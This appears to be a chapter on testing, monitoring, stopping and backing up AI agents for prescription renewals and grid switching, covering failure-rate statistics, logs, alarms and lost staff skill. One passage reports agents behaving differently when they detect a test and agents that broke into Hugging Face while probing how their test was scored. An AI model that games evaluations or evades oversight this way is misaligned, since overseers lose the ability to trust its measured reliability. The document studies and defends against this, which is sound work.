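Suppose an agent gets each request wrong with probability *p*, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* correct results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a test without failures rules out any *p* for which this chance is below 5%. The limit is therefore

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

An agent that passes 300 trials without a mistake may still have a failure rate of about 1%, because an agent with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a service with 400 requests a day, that rate would mean about four failures a day.

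| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | In the renewal service |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 4 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 every five days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 25 days |
| 120,000 | 0.0025% | 1 every 100 days |

The hospital group's agent handles 40,000 requests in 100 days, so showing that it fails at most once in that time means showing a failure rate below 1 in 40,000. That takes about 3 × 40,000 = 120,000 trials without a failure, or 300 days of silent running. At any volume, the test must last about three times as long as the target period. A grid agent that made five proposals a day would need only 1,500 trials, but these would also take 300 days. Simulation is faster, but simulated trials count only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

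A single failure in the test raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the group would need roughly 190,000 trials. Unnoticed failures also weaken the result. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, a clean record of 300 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.7%, rather than 1%.

The trials must also differ from one another. Running 30 cases ten times each gives 300 results but much less information than 300 separate cases, because an agent tends to succeed or fail on the same cases each time. A good average can also hide poor performance on a subgroup. If a drug accounts for one request a day, the hospital needs 300 days of trials to rule out a 1% failure rate for that drug.

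Good design can shorten the test considerably. Suppose tests with planted errors show that the action gate blocks 95% of the agent's serious mistakes. The agent then needs a failure rate of only 0.05%, because 0.05% × 5% = 0.0025%. Showing this takes 6,000 trials, or 15 days. The shortcut works only if the planted errors resemble real ones and the gate does not rely on the same false data as the agent. It is still more realistic than spending most of a year testing a model that its supplier may replace in the meantime.

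### Why the tested rate may not last

These calculations assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones, but an attacker can choose requests that don't. If one wording in a million makes the agent prepare the wrong dose, 120,000 ordinary trials will probably miss it, but someone who discovers it can use it repeatedly. Hospitals therefore need separate tests in which skilled people try to make the agent fail. Those tests can find weaknesses, but if the testers fail, that is only weak evidence that another attacker would fail too.

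A model update also means that earlier test results no longer show how the agent will perform in use. The new version may be better on average but worse on one drug, so the count of successful trials starts again from zero. Changing the agent's instructions or tools can have the same effect. The hospital should use a fixed version of the model, require notice before the supplier changes it, and keep several thousand past requests with known answers. Rerunning these requests after each change would take hours instead of months and would catch large faults, though not rare ones.

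ASD's ACSC warns that LLM-based agents may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, and recommends varying test conditions, including timing and the presence of other agents. The concern has some basis, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. An agent could recognise a test from invented patients with tidy charts and round numbers.

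Silent running offers better protection because the requests are real. The software should give the agent the same replies as in live use, since a message such as "order not sent" would reveal that the agent is not live. After release, the hospital can compare the agent's behaviour with how it behaved in silent running. If it used to open three documents per request and now opens one, staff should investigate even if no patient has complained.

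### Logs and alarms

To reconstruct a failure, investigators need a record that the agent could not have changed. In the renewal service, the action gate and the record system would therefore write log entries to separate storage. Each entry should include the agent, the request, the model version, the documents retrieved, the proposed command, the gate's decision and the name of any reviewer.

Al-Refai and colleagues call for tamper-evident logs, which reveal any change. One common method stores a short code with every entry, calculated from that entry and the code before it:

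*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

*H* is a function for which nobody can, in practice, find two inputs with the same result. If someone alters entry *e*₅, the code *h*₅ and all later codes no longer match. An intruder with full access could recalculate the codes, so the hospital should copy the latest one to another system every hour. The log will contain patients' data, so it needs the same protection as their charts.

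An alarm threshold should be based on ordinary daily variation. If the agent normally refers 10% of its 400 daily requests to staff, the average is 40 referrals a day and the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off above 58 referrals or below 22. The lower limit matters because a sudden fall could mean that the agent has stopped detecting problems. Chance alone would trigger this alarm about once a year, but with 20 such alarms, staff would get a false alarm every two or three weeks.

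A fault that affects only one drug can be hard to see in the total number of referrals. Suppose an update makes the agent refer all 12 of a drug's daily requests to staff. Referrals for that drug rise from about one a day to 12, but the total rises only from 40 to about 51, which is below the threshold. The hospital should therefore track each common drug separately and the rare ones as a group.

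CISA recommends that utilities set thresholds for returning to systems without AI. For the grid agent, the threshold could be based on the gate's comparison of predicted and measured line loadings, for example a difference of more than 10%. Ordinary software should enforce the threshold, because an operator in a busy control room may not have time to judge whether the agent is still reliable.

### Stopping the agent

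The stop control should make the gate refuse all further commands and the credential service cancel the agent's access. A message telling the agent to stop is not dependable, because the model might ignore or misread it. Any pharmacist, nurse or operator on duty should be able to use the stop control without asking permission. Restarting the agent should require a named manager and a known cause. Staff also need to practise using the stop control, because it may not work if nobody has tested it.

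Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault leaves it in a safe state. Stopping a renewal agent is usually safe for a few hours, because requests wait until it restarts or staff take over. The exception is a prescription change that takes two steps. If someone stops the agent after it cancels the old prescription but before it creates the new one, the patient has no prescription. The tool should therefore complete both steps or neither.

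Stopping halfway is more dangerous on a grid. Suppose a crew needs to work on a transformer that supplies a district. The operators first close a breaker that connects the district to a second transformer, then open the breakers on either side of the first. Between the two steps, both transformers feed the district, and a short circuit would draw current from both, possibly more than the breakers can interrupt. Operators accept this condition for a minute or so, but if an agent were doing the switching and stopped at that point, and nobody knew the next step, it could last much longer. If the steps were reversed, stopping after the first would leave the district without power.

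The grid agent should therefore deliver the complete sequence before the first breaker moves. The gate checks the state of the grid after every step and marks the points where it is safe to wait. If someone stops the agent, it cannot propose anything new, but the operators can use the sequence to continue to the next safe point or return to the last one. They can still interrupt the sequence at any step if a person is in danger, and protective relays keep working throughout.

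### Reversing completed actions

Stopping an agent prevents new errors but does not undo earlier ones. ASD's ACSC recommends keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can return to one that behaved well. This restores the software but does not correct the prescriptions the faulty version issued. If the agent has long-term memory, staff must also remove the notes it saved while it was faulty.

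Suppose an update causes a fault in every renewal, staff notice after three days, and patients collect their tablets 48 hours after a renewal. Staff find 1,200 affected prescriptions in the log. Pharmacies can still cancel about 800. About 400 patients already have their tablets, and calling them at five minutes each takes about 33 hours of staff time. The calls should start with the drugs that can do the most harm, so staff need to be able to sort the log by drug and dose.

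Reversing an action requires the same checks as any other action. A program that cancelled all 1,200 prescriptions at once would leave some patients without medicine, including those whose renewals were correct. On the grid, operators cannot just run a switching sequence backwards, because demand may have changed. They need a new plan, and the gate has to check it against current readings.

### Outages and withdrawal of a model

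Most hospitals and utilities will rent a model from an AI company, so a failure at that company can stop the agent even if everything on site works. One supplier's mistake can quickly disrupt many unrelated organisations. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours, including many in hospitals. The incident involved neither an attack nor AI.

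A supplier can also withdraw a model permanently. AI companies regularly retire old versions, and they may restrict a model because of a safety problem, a legal dispute or a government order. The owner then has to move to a version it has not tested. The contract should therefore give the owner enough notice to take a replacement through every release stage, with an exception for urgent safety problems.

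A second model is a useful backup only if it has passed the same tests with the same tools. Even then, both models may run in the same data centre and fail together. A hospital could instead run a model with publicly available weights (the numbers that define it) on its own computers. No supplier could then switch it off, but the hospital would have to maintain the hardware and might have to accept a weaker model. For most services, people who can do the work without the agent are a more dependable backup than a second model.

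### Working without the agent

Hospitals already have downtime procedures for when the electronic record is unavailable. Staff use paper forms and a recent read-only copy of medication lists, and when the system returns they enter what they did. A renewal service needs a similar plan for when only the agent is unavailable. The website should keep accepting requests and sort them by the day each patient's tablets run out, so that patients who will run out soonest come first.

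The plan fails if there aren't enough staff to carry it out. If the hospital group has only enough staff to handle 100 of the 400 daily requests by hand, the backlog grows by 300 a day and reaches 1,500 after a five-day outage. The group could borrow staff from other clinics, ask pharmacists to extend prescriptions where the law allows, and prioritize patients with less than three days' supply. When the agent is back in service, it should work through the backlog at a rate the reviewers can follow.

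Utilities have more experience of manual operation. In December 2015, attackers opened breakers at Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and restored power within hours by closing the breakers by hand. The crews could do this because the equipment had manual controls and they knew how to use them. The companies' control systems took much longer to recover.

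Losing the hypothetical grid agent would be less serious, because the operators would still have their screens, solver and telephones. They would still need printed switching procedures for common faults and enough practice to write a switching sequence themselves. CISA advises that utilities' safety and incident plans include ways to bypass or replace an AI system. It also notes that keeping people involved in decisions maintains the training they need in an emergency.

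### Evidence of lost skill

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI for spotting polyps. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

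The comparison closely resembles an outage because it measures people who have grown used to a tool and must suddenly work without it. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. In a published response, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 and suggested that doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier or more tired. The results with AI lend this some support, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients in the 734 later examinations that used it, which is also below the earlier rate. If lost skill were the only change, the tool should have made up for at least part of it. It may have done so, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would produce the same pattern.

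The study is therefore a reason to measure skill, but it doesn't prove that three months with AI causes a lasting loss. It also concerns a visual task, whereas reviewing a renewal or planning a switching sequence depends more on reasoning. Evidence from aviation suggests that reasoning skills may be more fragile. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft had held up fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and working out the next step without the automation. With so few pilots, the size of the effect is uncertain. The result suggests that a control-room operator may remember how to open a breaker but be slow to work out which one to open.

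The hospital group can keep its staff in practice by sending them 40 randomly chosen requests a day to handle without the agent. At five minutes each, these take a little over three hours. The group can also use them to keep comparing the staff with the agent, and a rise in the staff's error rate or handling time would be an early sign of lost skill. The utility could run one planned shift a month with the agent off and add simulator exercises for rare faults. If operators can no longer plan a safe sequence in the time the grid allows, the utility should reduce its use of the agent until they can.
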